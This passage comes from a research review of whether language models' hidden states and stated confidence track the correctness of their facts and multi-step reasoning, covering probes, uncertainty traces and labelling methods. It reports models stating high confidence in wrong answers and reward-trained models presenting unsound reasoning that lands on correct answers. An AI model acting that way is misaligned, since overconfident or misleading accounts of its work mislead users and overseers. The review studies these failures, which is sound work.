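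The direct tests of transfer are more convincing. For each task, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on the other six, and it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the task itself. They then used labels from the target task to find the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' directions, but this also did worse than the task's own probe. A more complex probe, with sixteen small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than a simple one.

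Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but more than two-thirds on some tasks. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it also accepted only 24% of the right answers.

Two details of the study weaken the case that this is a problem with reasoning. Biology questions were isolated from general knowledge much as mathematics was, though the paper describes them as a different domain, not as requiring more steps. Also, a single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven probes trained on one dataset each. A probe apparently needs some labelled examples of each kind of question, but one direction can then work fairly well for all of them.

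### Comparing a model's own states with another model's

*Privileged knowledge* is information about a model's own success that other models' hidden states don't contain. *Masked by Consensus* tests for it by predicting each model's success once from its own hidden states and once from another model's hidden states for the same question. If the model's own states give better predictions, it has privileged knowledge.

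The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. On the full sets, a model's own states did not reliably predict its success better than other models' states did. Gemma's states did have this advantage on factual questions, but they were usually the best at predicting the other models' success as well, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

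That comparison is flawed because any two of these models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose Gemma's states contain a private signal that Gemma will succeed. A probe that reads those states can use the signal to predict Llama's success, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. The signal about Gemma then looks like information about Llama, and Llama's own states seem to add nothing.

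To avoid this, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. Gemma and Llama, for example, differed on 1,588 of 10,000 trivia questions. Training on these questions alone would have spoiled the test, because a probe could then predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's and reversing the answer.

On the disputed factual questions, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This test puts a probe of the other model's states at a disadvantage, because a sign that Gemma will succeed is now a sign that Llama will fail. But this can mislead the probe only if Gemma's states contain information specific to Gemma, which would itself be privileged knowledge.

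The advantage was small. The paper's figure of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a version of the test that added Qwen3 32B as a rival, the AUROCs of the three original models rose by only 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The percentages also imply that a probe on a model's own states had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed facts, so even privileged knowledge was little better than chance.

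The advantage appeared about a third of the way through the layers and grew from there, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling the answer. The advantage also held on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts. The models had no documents to read, so they had to recall both facts. Models can therefore still have privileged knowledge on questions with more than one step, perhaps because they differ in which of the facts they remember.

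The researchers found no such advantage in mathematics. On MATH, a set of 10,000 problems, the difference was close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, a set of 1,000 school-level word problems, a model's own states usually gave worse predictions than another model's. This surprising result is unreliable because each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 of the problems.

The study also allowed models at most 32 tokens to answer a factual question, but up to 2,048 to work through a mathematics problem. In both cases, the probes read only the question. If one model solves a problem and another fails because of a slip halfway through, a signal at the end of the question is unlikely to reveal the slip. The result shows that models have little private information about how their reasoning will turn out before they begin, but it doesn't rule out a private signal that appears once they start.

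### Statements that take more steps to check

The studies so far compare facts with mathematics, which differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the number of steps. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps within each subject. They gave models true and false statements and trained probes on the hidden state at the final full stop to distinguish the two. The probes test whether the hidden state reflects the truth of a statement the model reads, not whether the model's own answer will be right.

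The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The table describes the nine kinds of statement and shows how well a probe trained on each kind did on that kind.

| Kind of statement | What checking it takes | How well a probe separates true from false |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | One fact | Almost perfectly, from early layers |
| A city is not in a country | One fact and a negation | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
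| Two cities are in two countries | Two facts | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| Exactly two of two cities are in a country | Two facts, with no real counting | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| Exactly two of five cities are in a country | Five facts and a count | AUROC of about 0.8, in later layers |
| Exact counts for two countries among six cities | Six facts and two counts | Late, with heavy overlap |
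| 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation | Well, but only in later layers |
| (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations | Late, with heavy overlap |
| (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations | Late, with still more overlap |

Having to recall two facts instead of one lowered performance only a little, but having to count lowered it a lot. To find where the drop began, Poulis and colleagues made versions of the counting task with lists of two to five cities. Performance dropped between two cities and three, and fell very little after that. A model given two cities can just check whether both are in the country, but with three it has to keep a count, and this seems to matter more than how many facts it has to recall.

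The probes in the table were trained and tested on the same kind of statement. Probes did worse when tested on a different kind. A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city lists. Training on harder arithmetic didn't fix this either, since a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

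Poulis and colleagues also found that an early layer can seem to track truth when it does not. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on similar statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims, would be expected to do this. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

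However, some probes trained on arithmetic also worked on facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on single operations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of factual statement. When the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the average rose to 1.0. With these prompts, even a probe trained on two operations averaged 0.96 on those facts. Once a model has computed whether a statement is true, it may represent the result in much the same way for sums as for facts about cities. The prompts helped less consistently elsewhere. In the two Gemma models, they mainly helped probes trained on counting to work on simple facts.

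Length may account for some of the decline, because the harder statements were also longer. The researchers also didn't check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly when asked. If a model can't count five cities, for example, it has no correct verdict for a probe to find. They also used only linear probes at one position, so they may have missed a signal that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over several tokens.

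### Three explanations for the failed transfer

*Masked by Consensus* suggests that models lack privileged knowledge in mathematics because the difficulty of a reasoning problem may be visible in the problem itself. Any capable reader can see that a problem is complicated, but whether a model remembers an obscure singer depends on what it has read, which another model can't know.

The researchers tested how much of the probe's signal comes from vocabulary alone. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the model a sentence listing them, and trained a new probe on the result. On MATH, the new probe kept 76% of the original's advantage over chance, presumably because a word like "eigenvalue" reveals the topic. It kept 54% to 75% on the factual sets, so most of the signal for facts also comes from what a question mentions. On GSM1K, it did no better than chance. The difficulty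 of a school word problem depends on how its quantities are related, which a list of nouns such as "savings account" doesn't show.

The visible difficulty of a problem can explain why another model's states predict a model's success in mathematics as well as its own do, but not why a trivia probe fails on word problems. If models had a general signal of difficulty, it should carry over to word problems, as it apparently did to single sums. Visible difficulty also can't explain how Orgad and colleagues' probes picked better answers out of thirty attempts at the same problem. And it is little help to someone deciding how far to trust a particular argument, because it would give a sound argument for adopting a neighbour's currency the same score as a bad argument on the same question.

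Models may have signals for both factual questions and multi-step problems, but along different directions in their activations. The probes trained on GSM8K are the most direct evidence for this, since they detected a signal in the same models and at the same layers where the trivia probe detected none. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports a similar result with other mathematics problems. Azizian and colleagues' combinations of directions also support this, as does the five-city list, for which a probe trained on the right task did much better than one trained on a similar task.

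The probe that carried over from single sums to facts is evidence against a strict version of this explanation, because it shows that some directions work for both, at least for statements the model can check quickly. Tasks may share only part of their signal, and how much of the shared part a probe finds probably depends on the layer, the prompt and the training examples.

If this explanation is right, the second premise is true but doesn't show much. The signal for trivia doesn't extend to word problems, but it doesn't extend reliably to biology either. A model could still learn to track its reasoning from labelled examples of reasoning. It could also use more than one direction, since a whole network can combine many. Kadavath and colleagues got good predictions on four very different tasks by training one model on all of them. The difficulty would then be getting the labels.

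*A model may be unable to do the whole computation in one pass, and so have no result yet to track.* A transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth of a single sum becomes readable only in the later layers, which leaves few layers for a second operation that needs the result of the first. If the model never computes (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8), its hidden states can't show whether 13 is the right answer. This explanation fits Poulis and colleagues' results well, including the sharp drop when a list grows from two cities to three.

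This explanation fits the GSM8K result less well. A model has to work out the answer to register that a statement is true, but it can register that it will probably fail just by recognising a kind of problem it can't do. A person can be sure they would get 531 times 955 wrong in their head without knowing the product. The trivia direction ranked such sums well, so a model can have a useful signal of failure even when it can't do the computation.

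This explanation is also the most hopeful for reasoning models. When a model writes down 52 and then 4, it can read both numbers back and has only one division left to check. A good test would be to let a model write out the value of each bracket in Poulis and colleagues' statements, then see whether the truth becomes as easy to read as it is for a single operation. None of these five studies did this. All used small or mid-sized models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters and mostly under 10 billion. Three read the hidden states before the model had written any reasoning, or gave it no chance to write any, and the other two mainly read them at or after the answer. Probing a model while it is still writing a long trace could give quite different results.

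Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the answer helps more when the model has something to work out. Between the end of the question and the answer, the AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.10 for trivia, depending on the model, and by 0.13 to 0.23 for mathematics.

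## What models register and report while they reason

A reasoning model often reaches several answers within one trace. Zhang and colleagues built probes that read the model's hidden states at these intermediate answers. Their results are the best evidence that a model can have a usable signal about its own multi-step work, even if its signal for facts doesn't extend to that work.

### Probes on intermediate answers

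The study covered six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek R1, and the sixth, QwQ 32B, through reward training. The researchers cut each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested that the model was starting again. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the answer from each stretch and compared it with the answer key. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the stretch to predict whether the answer matched. The researchers settled on a purely linear probe in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so the signal was often easy to read.

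Three of the datasets contain math problems: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table's AUROC column is for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other columns give the range over all six models.

| Dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (Llama 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.82 |
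| MATH | 0.03–0.13 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.84 |
| AIME | 0.08–0.14 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.80 |
| KnowLogic | 0.03–0.10 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues claim an ECE below 0.1 and an AUROC above 0.7 throughout. Their figures don't quite support this, but the results for GSM8K and MATH are good.

The results for logic are weaker. Calibration was about as good as elsewhere, but the Llama probe's Brier score of 0.23 is hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Its probabilities must have stayed close to the average accuracy, which is enough for a low ECE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the results are weaker because the models had trained on more mathematics than logic.

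Similarly, QwQ's probe on GSM8K had an ECE of only 0.03, yet it classed nearly every answer as right, including nearly all the wrong ones. The AIME results should also be read with caution, since each test used only 25 to 30 problems. For the Llama model, the reported precision and recall imply that about 12% of the AIME test answers were right. Giving every answer a probability of 12% would give a Brier score of about 0.10, no worse than the probe's 0.11.

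The probes transferred between subjects better than the trivia probes in earlier studies did. For the Llama model, a probe trained on logic had an AUROC of 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.74 on MATH. Its ECE was 0.17 and 0.19, so it could rank mathematical answers but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic, but even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67, so much of the weakness comes from the puzzles rather than the transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe, which did little better than chance on word problems, was applied before the model had written anything. Probing after an attempt may pick up a more general signal, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

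Some of the signal appears before the answer. On MATH, the Llama probe was 79% accurate at the end of a stretch, roughly 69% halfway through and 65% a tenth of the way in. Calling every answer right would have been about 70% accurate, so the two earlier accuracies don't beat that baseline. The AUROC also rose as the answer approached, with the largest gains near the start and just before the end.

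To find out whether the model acts on this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens, with a threshold of 0.8.

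Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have information about correctness that they fail to use. In their experiment, the model kept writing long after a probe could have been used to stop it. But training on traces full of rechecking does little to teach a model to stop early, however confident it is, so the extra text doesn't prove that this information has no influence on what the model writes.

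The same study found a much weaker signal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't write long traces, and suggests that training on long traces strengthens self-checking. But the comparison is uneven because the instruct model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 examples to learn from, while the reasoning model gave more than 6,000 intermediate answers.

### Three ways for a trace to go wrong

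Some of what such probes detect may be visible in the text. A trace with many second thoughts is probably more likely to end in a wrong answer, and a simple program can count them. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a predictor based on the text, but Subhnil and colleagues did. They had Qwen3 4B and 8B write 144,000 traces each on hard mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a probe on the hidden states and another predictor on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared.

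The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text features reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe led by at least 0.05, which it didn't. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, to about the same level as the probe alone. So the hidden states seem to contain the information in those text features, plus a little more. The probe's signal is enough to help a user, but most of its advantage over chance doesn't require access to the model's internals.

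The study's main question was which wrong traces the probe catches. The researchers estimated the continuation value, the chance of still reaching the right answer, by letting the model finish the solution from many points in each trace. Because a model can recover from a bad patch, they looked at the best chance still to come:

V\*(t) = the highest continuation value at step t or at any later step

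A wrong trace is a *capability gap* if V\* is at most 10% before the first step, meaning the model had hardly any chance on that problem. It is a *near miss* if V\* stays above 10% to the end. Every other wrong trace starts above 10%, then falls to 10% or below at some step and never rises above it again. That step can be called the failing step, and the trace a spoiled one.

Suppose the chance of success is 60% at the start and then 50%, 5%, 40%, 8% and 2% after each of five steps. The fourth step is the failing one. The drop to 5% after the second step doesn't count, because the chance recovered to 40% after the third.

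In a sample of 22,877 wrong traces from the 4B model, about 55% were capability gaps, 39% were spoiled and 5% were near misses. The next table shows how often the probe missed each kind, that is, gave the finished trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of wrong trace | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Spoiled by one step | 71% | 81% |
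| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

A well-calibrated probe can produce rates that look this poor. Only about a fifth of all the traces were wrong, and when most answers are right, a calibrated probe with moderate information will give most of the wrong ones a better than even chance of being right. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% would catch more wrong traces but also reject more right ones.

Comparing the kinds of failure is more informative. Spoiled traces might be longer or come from harder problems, so the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. At 8B, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to overlook a spoiled trace than a near miss. At 4B, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set for a meaningful effect.

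The answer may still be unsettled at the end of a near miss, since a fresh attempt from its last steps would sometimes succeed. By the end of a spoiled trace, the model may have settled on a wrong answer, which could look much the same internally as settling on a right one. Subhnil and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would match the pattern for facts, where a strong false association between Obama and Chicago looks much like real knowledge.

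A second probe used the same hidden states, but for wrong traces its training target was the measured chance of success at each point instead of the final verdict. The original 8B probe gave a spoiled trace a higher score than a near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe did so 40% of the time. The new target probably explains much of this difference, because near misses by definition have a better chance of success at the end, though the two probes also differed in other ways. Because the labels and design that researchers choose help determine which failures score lowest, a probe's score is not a direct reading of the model's confidence.

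When a model fails a problem, knowing whether it could have solved it helps in deciding whether to retry. A classifier trained to tell these cases apart after the attempt, using a much larger set of features from the model's middle layers, reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8B model and 0.67 for the 4B model. The best predictors that used no internal information reached 0.67 and 0.62, and predictors using the ordinary hidden states did worse than those.

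### Finding the failing step

The probes did badly at finding the failing step, which means picking one step out of a long trace. Detecting a wrong answer takes only one yes-or-no judgement per trace.

Failing steps typically come late in a trace, 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a *length rule*, which always places the failing step at the same fraction of the trace, regardless of what the model wrote. A prediction counted as a hit if it fell within two steps of the failing step.

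For the 4B model, the researchers trained a probe specifically for this task. Its input was the whole finished trace, and it was trained on 8,971 examples with a labelled failing step. On 2,289 new examples, its hit rate was 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. They repeated the training ten times, and the probe never beat the rule. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimated the chance of success at each step. Its hit rate was at best 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

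Some results hinted that the hidden states contain more than this. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training setups. The original probe for wrong answers also gave lower scores at the failing step than at other steps, and in the 8B model this dip remained when the researchers compared the failing step only with steps at similar positions.

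Poor labels may explain part of the failure. The researchers estimated each chance of success from 4 to 16 attempts and checked only about 60% of the steps. Two sets of labels gave different kinds of failure for 84 of the 815 spoiled traces they shared. For about half of the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would score under these conditions, and Subhnil and colleagues say that the hidden states may still encode the failing step. The result also covers only one model family and one kind of problem.

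Even so, a model can have fairly good information about whether its answer is wrong but less accessible information about where it went wrong. A low score for the argument about adopting a neighbour's currency would be a reason to distrust the recommendation, but a reader who wanted to repair the argument would still not know whether to recheck the trade figures, the account of interest rates or the inference from one to the other.

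The failing step is also only a proxy for where the argument fails. It marks the point after which this model no longer reaches the right answer, and a continuation that reaches that answer by an invalid argument counts as a success. So a probe that found every failing step could still be poor at judging justification status.

### How uncertainty changes over a trace

Researchers can also track a model's uncertainty as it writes, without training a probe on its hidden states. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At every token, they measured how spread out the next-token probabilities were, how close the chosen token's probability was to 50%, and how far the prediction would move if the model's weights changed slightly. They took the same three measurements for the model's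 eventual answer, which gave six curves for each reasoning trace. They summarised each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

A simple classifier used these thirty numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. On GSM8K, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the models. On ProntoQA, a set of small deduction problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, so for some models it did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness on logic, though with different methods and mostly different models.

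On GSM8K, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 from the first 300 tokens alone. For non-reasoning models like Qwen2.5, however, 300 tokens may often be the whole trace. In a separate study, one such model wrote only about 235 tokens per GSM8K problem.

Wrong traces generally had higher uncertainty throughout, except that the measure of sensitivity to the weights was higher than usual for their steps but lower than usual for their answers. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as the model taking unfamiliar steps towards an answer that resembles its training data. The interpretation depends on an approximation they can't fully check. If it is right, wrong answers can resemble the training data more than right ones do, which would make them hard to detect from the answer alone. The paper also contradicts itself about which traces show a steeper fall in uncertainty. They are the correct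 ones according to the abstract and the incorrect ones according to the discussion.

One example shows how hard it is to find an error by looking for peaks in a model's uncertainty. A small Qwen3 model had to work out how much more likely one outcome with a die was than another. It correctly calculated 50% and 25% and considered both the difference and the ratio, but chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. The arithmetic was right under either reading of the question, and the error was in choosing between them. When the model committed to the ratio, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But its uncertainty also peaked in many other places, most sharply at the opening and at the heading before the final answer. Only someone who already knew where the error was could have picked out the right peak.

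In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had a model (mainly Qwen2.5 7B) finish the solution five times after each reasoning step, then computed the entropy of the five answers. The entropy is zero if all five agree and about 0.67 if they split three to two. Zhao counted a trace as steady if the entropy never rose from one step to the next.

On the full GSM8K test set, 93.2% of steady traces reached the right answer, against 81.7% of the others. On 500 MATH problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, and traces with three or more rises in entropy were right only 9.7% of the time. In a pilot of 300 GSM8K problems, the total fall in entropy from start to finish had almost no relationship with correctness, because a model can become very sure of a wrong answer.

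Longer traces have more chances for the entropy to rise, and they tend to come from harder problems. In the pilot, steady traces kept their advantage after controlling for length and a rough measure of difficulty. However, the signal predicts only whether the final answer is correct. A model that confidently repeats a misreading at every step will still produce a steady trace.

### Does confidence get worse with every step?

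Zhao's pilot also found that confidence scores became less well calibrated as an argument went on, but this is not direct support for the claim that long chains are harder to track. Zhao converted the average token probability in each step into a confidence score, and the calibration error rose from 0.195 at the first step to 0.357 at the eighth.

Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so the scores measure how well each step's token probabilities predict whether the final answer is correct. A sound first step counts as overconfident if the attempt later goes wrong. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model could distinguish valid steps from invalid ones.

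Calibration error may have risen because the problems with more steps were harder, rather than because the model's confidence changed. At the first step, every confidence score lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while the model solved 63% of the problems. That gap of about 0.18 makes up nearly all of the calibration error at that step. Zhao reports that average confidence stayed nearly constant at later steps. But only 25 problems in that comparison had an eighth step (another count in the paper gives 42), and they were probably harder than average. If the model solved about half of them, the same confidence would produce a much larger error. A better test would follow the same problems from the first step to the last.

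The starting level is also uncertain. The results by group in Zhao's full GSM8K run imply that the same model solved about 90% of the problems there, instead of 63%. If its confidence scores were still around 0.81, it was underconfident.

### Stated confidence when models think for longer

Mei and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to write an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The models often gave more than 85% even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on two older tests where they rarely made mistakes, but poorly calibrated on harder ones. For all but Claude, the calibration error fell almost in a straight line as accuracy rose, as it would if a model wrote about 90% every time. Claude's confidence varied more with its accuracy.

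These models date from December 2024 to February 2025, several generations ago, so their exact figures are of little use for judging current systems. The experiment on thinking time is still worth examining because people often cite it as evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident.

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut calibration error by 5.5. SimpleQA tests factual recall, which longer thinking can do little to improve. There, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. Longer reasoning therefore did the clearest harm on single facts, while calibration improved on questions where reasoning helped. This makes the study weaker support than it first appears for the claim that training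 has left models with a particular problem tracking uncertainty in chains of reasoning.

The researchers also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because accuracy on these is zero, the calibration error equals the average confidence. From low to high reasoning, o3-mini's average confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2.

That is bad for a user who sees only those answers, but it doesn't show that the model's tracking got worse. If its confidence rose by 7 points on wrong answers and by 15 on right ones, the two groups would be easier to separate. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results can't distinguish this case from one in which confidence rose equally on both.

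### Asking a model to check its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh session of the same model review each trace and give a new confidence in the original answer. In one version, they asked neutrally how uncertain the model was. In another, they told it to look for flaws. In the strictest version, they told it to look for flaws and also hid the earlier confidence figure.

The neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse on average. The prompts that asked for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident after reviewing its traces, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

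The improvements are hard to interpret because telling an overconfident model to find flaws will probably lower its confidence in good and bad arguments alike, which would reduce its calibration error even if it found no real flaw. On StrategyQA, where the models were right more often, the strictest prompt slightly increased the average error, as one would expect if it lowered confidence in all arguments. To show that models can check arguments, researchers would need to show that confidence fell more for the flawed traces than for the sound ones.

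Zhao tried a form of self-assessment that takes less compute, giving Qwen2.5 7B each question and its own final answer, without the reasoning, and asking for its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with whether the answers were right. On the same problems, whether the trace was steady had a correlation of 0.20 with correctness. Both correlations are low, but the model's behaviour while solving the problems contained information about correctness that its stated confidence almost entirely lacked.

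This resembles the gap that Orgad and colleagues found on mathematics between Mistral's hidden states and its verdicts on its own answers. These small models can have an internal signal even when their stated confidence is bad. Outside researchers can't make the same comparison for a closed model like o3-mini. When it gives 90% confidence to a wrong answer, it may have had no internal signal that the answer might be wrong, or it may have had one that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

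## How reasoning quality is labelled, and what each label misses

Most probes that detect reasoning errors were trained on labels that record only whether the final answer matched an answer key. The third premise of the argument that chains of reasoning are harder to track than facts is that good labels for the reasoning itself are hard to get. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the kind of reasoning.

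A researcher labels a recalled fact by comparing it with a reference answer, and a program can do this for thousands of answers in seconds. Some reference answers are wrong, however. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. They dropped one question about metal fatigue because its answer depended on whether the cut-off was one million or ten million cycles, and both are standard. The physics questions take several steps of reasoning, so answer keys for simple facts probably contain fewer errors.

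The table compares the factual label with five labels that researchers use for reasoning.

| Label | What it measures | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, for a fact | Whether the claim is true | Writing the answer key | Wrong or ambiguous keys |
| Reference answer, for a conclusion | Whether the conclusion is true | Writing the answer key | Passes bad arguments for true conclusions |
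| Human judgement of each step | Whether each step is true or follows | Hours of expert work per problem | Experts disagree about where the error is |
| Rollout success rate | How often a model can still reach the right answer | Many completions per step | Overlooks small chances and counts lucky successes |
| Grading by another model | Whether that model finds a fault | One or more model calls per trace | Leans on the conclusion and repeats the same mistakes |
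| Formal proof checking | Whether a formal statement follows from formal assumptions | Translation into a formal language | The formal statement may not be the intended one |

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A final-answer label misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected cases of this from a small Qwen3 model that they had trained with rewards for right answers. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three steps: reflect it in the horizontal axis, move it up by two, and reflect it in the vertical axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the model had to find where it started. The model mistook each step for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right, because every two rounds bring the point back to where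 it was, but nothing in the solution suggested that the model had noticed this.

The annotators sorted such solutions into six kinds. The most common flaw was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In other solutions, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule, or assumed without argument that a triangle was equilateral. The "miracle steps" in the title are jumps from confused or failed work to the correct result, with no derivation in between.

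To see where those results came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. The model may have remembered the answers from pretraining, although they note that the evidence is only correlational. If it did, the label "correct" on those traces reflects successful recall, and a probe trained on it would partly learn about factual memory.

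Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. Among right answers, the share with flawed reasoning was 4 of 29 (13.8%) for GPT-5, 8 of 27 (29.6%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 (42.3%) for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 (48%) for o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never by sound reasoning, so these aren't general rates. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because the model wrote so little working that the annotators found it hard to judge.

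In a broader sample, human annotators checked 859 right answers from two versions of Mang's small model and judged the reasoning flawed in 304 (35%). The share was 14% on MATH and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that the rate rose with difficulty in models from 2024. Among these, a mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion.

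Yeadon and colleagues found a lower rate for stronger and more recent models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

That count includes any false claim, even one that the conclusion doesn't rest on, so the share of right answers whose argument fails is presumably smaller. But it leaves out gaps, because Yeadon's rules don't treat a plausible claim as an error merely for lacking proof. On one of Mang's questions, Gemini and Claude found a repeating pattern and asserted, without proof, that it would continue. Mang's annotators counted this as a flaw, but it would probably pass under Yeadon's rules. Comparing the two studies' rates therefore can't show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026.

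Other studies use still looser or narrower definitions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning, but it defines "flawed" as falling below a cut-off on its own score. *GRACE* (2026) found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. This figure is a share of flawed traces, while the other rates are shares of right answers. An unfaithful step can also be true, as in one of the paper's cases, where a model ignored the passage it was given and used a fact from memory.

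Even when only 16% of right answers come from flawed reasoning, a good AUROC is hard to interpret. Suppose a signal perfectly predicts whether the final answer is right but contains no other information, and a researcher uses it to separate Yeadon's 130 traces without errors from the 107 with an error. Of those 107, 83 have wrong answers and score lower than the error-free traces, while 24 have right answers and tie with them. The AUROC is (83 + 12)/107, or 0.89, which would suggest that the model tracks its reasoning very well. Among right answers alone, the same signal has an AUROC of 0.5. A test of whether a model tracks its reasoning therefore has to report results for right answers separately, which requires a label for the reasoning itself.

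### Experts who check every step

People can judge the reasoning steps directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made this approach well known. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, reward models (models that score solutions) improved when trained on flaws that people had marked in solutions, and the better reward models led to higher accuracy in mathematics.

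Such labels mostly measure local validity, and experts can apply them whether or not the answer is right. But experts tend to agree much more on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. In a pilot for Yeadon's study, six annotators scored the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether there was an error. They agreed on the first false step only 43% of the time, or 64% if answers one step apart count as agreement. The annotators disagreed most about whether a model has made an error if it tries a bad approach and then abandons it.

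Eighteen solutions is a small sample, but the main study had similar results. In that study, Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with labels from a structured debate between two models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, it was the same one 51% of the time.

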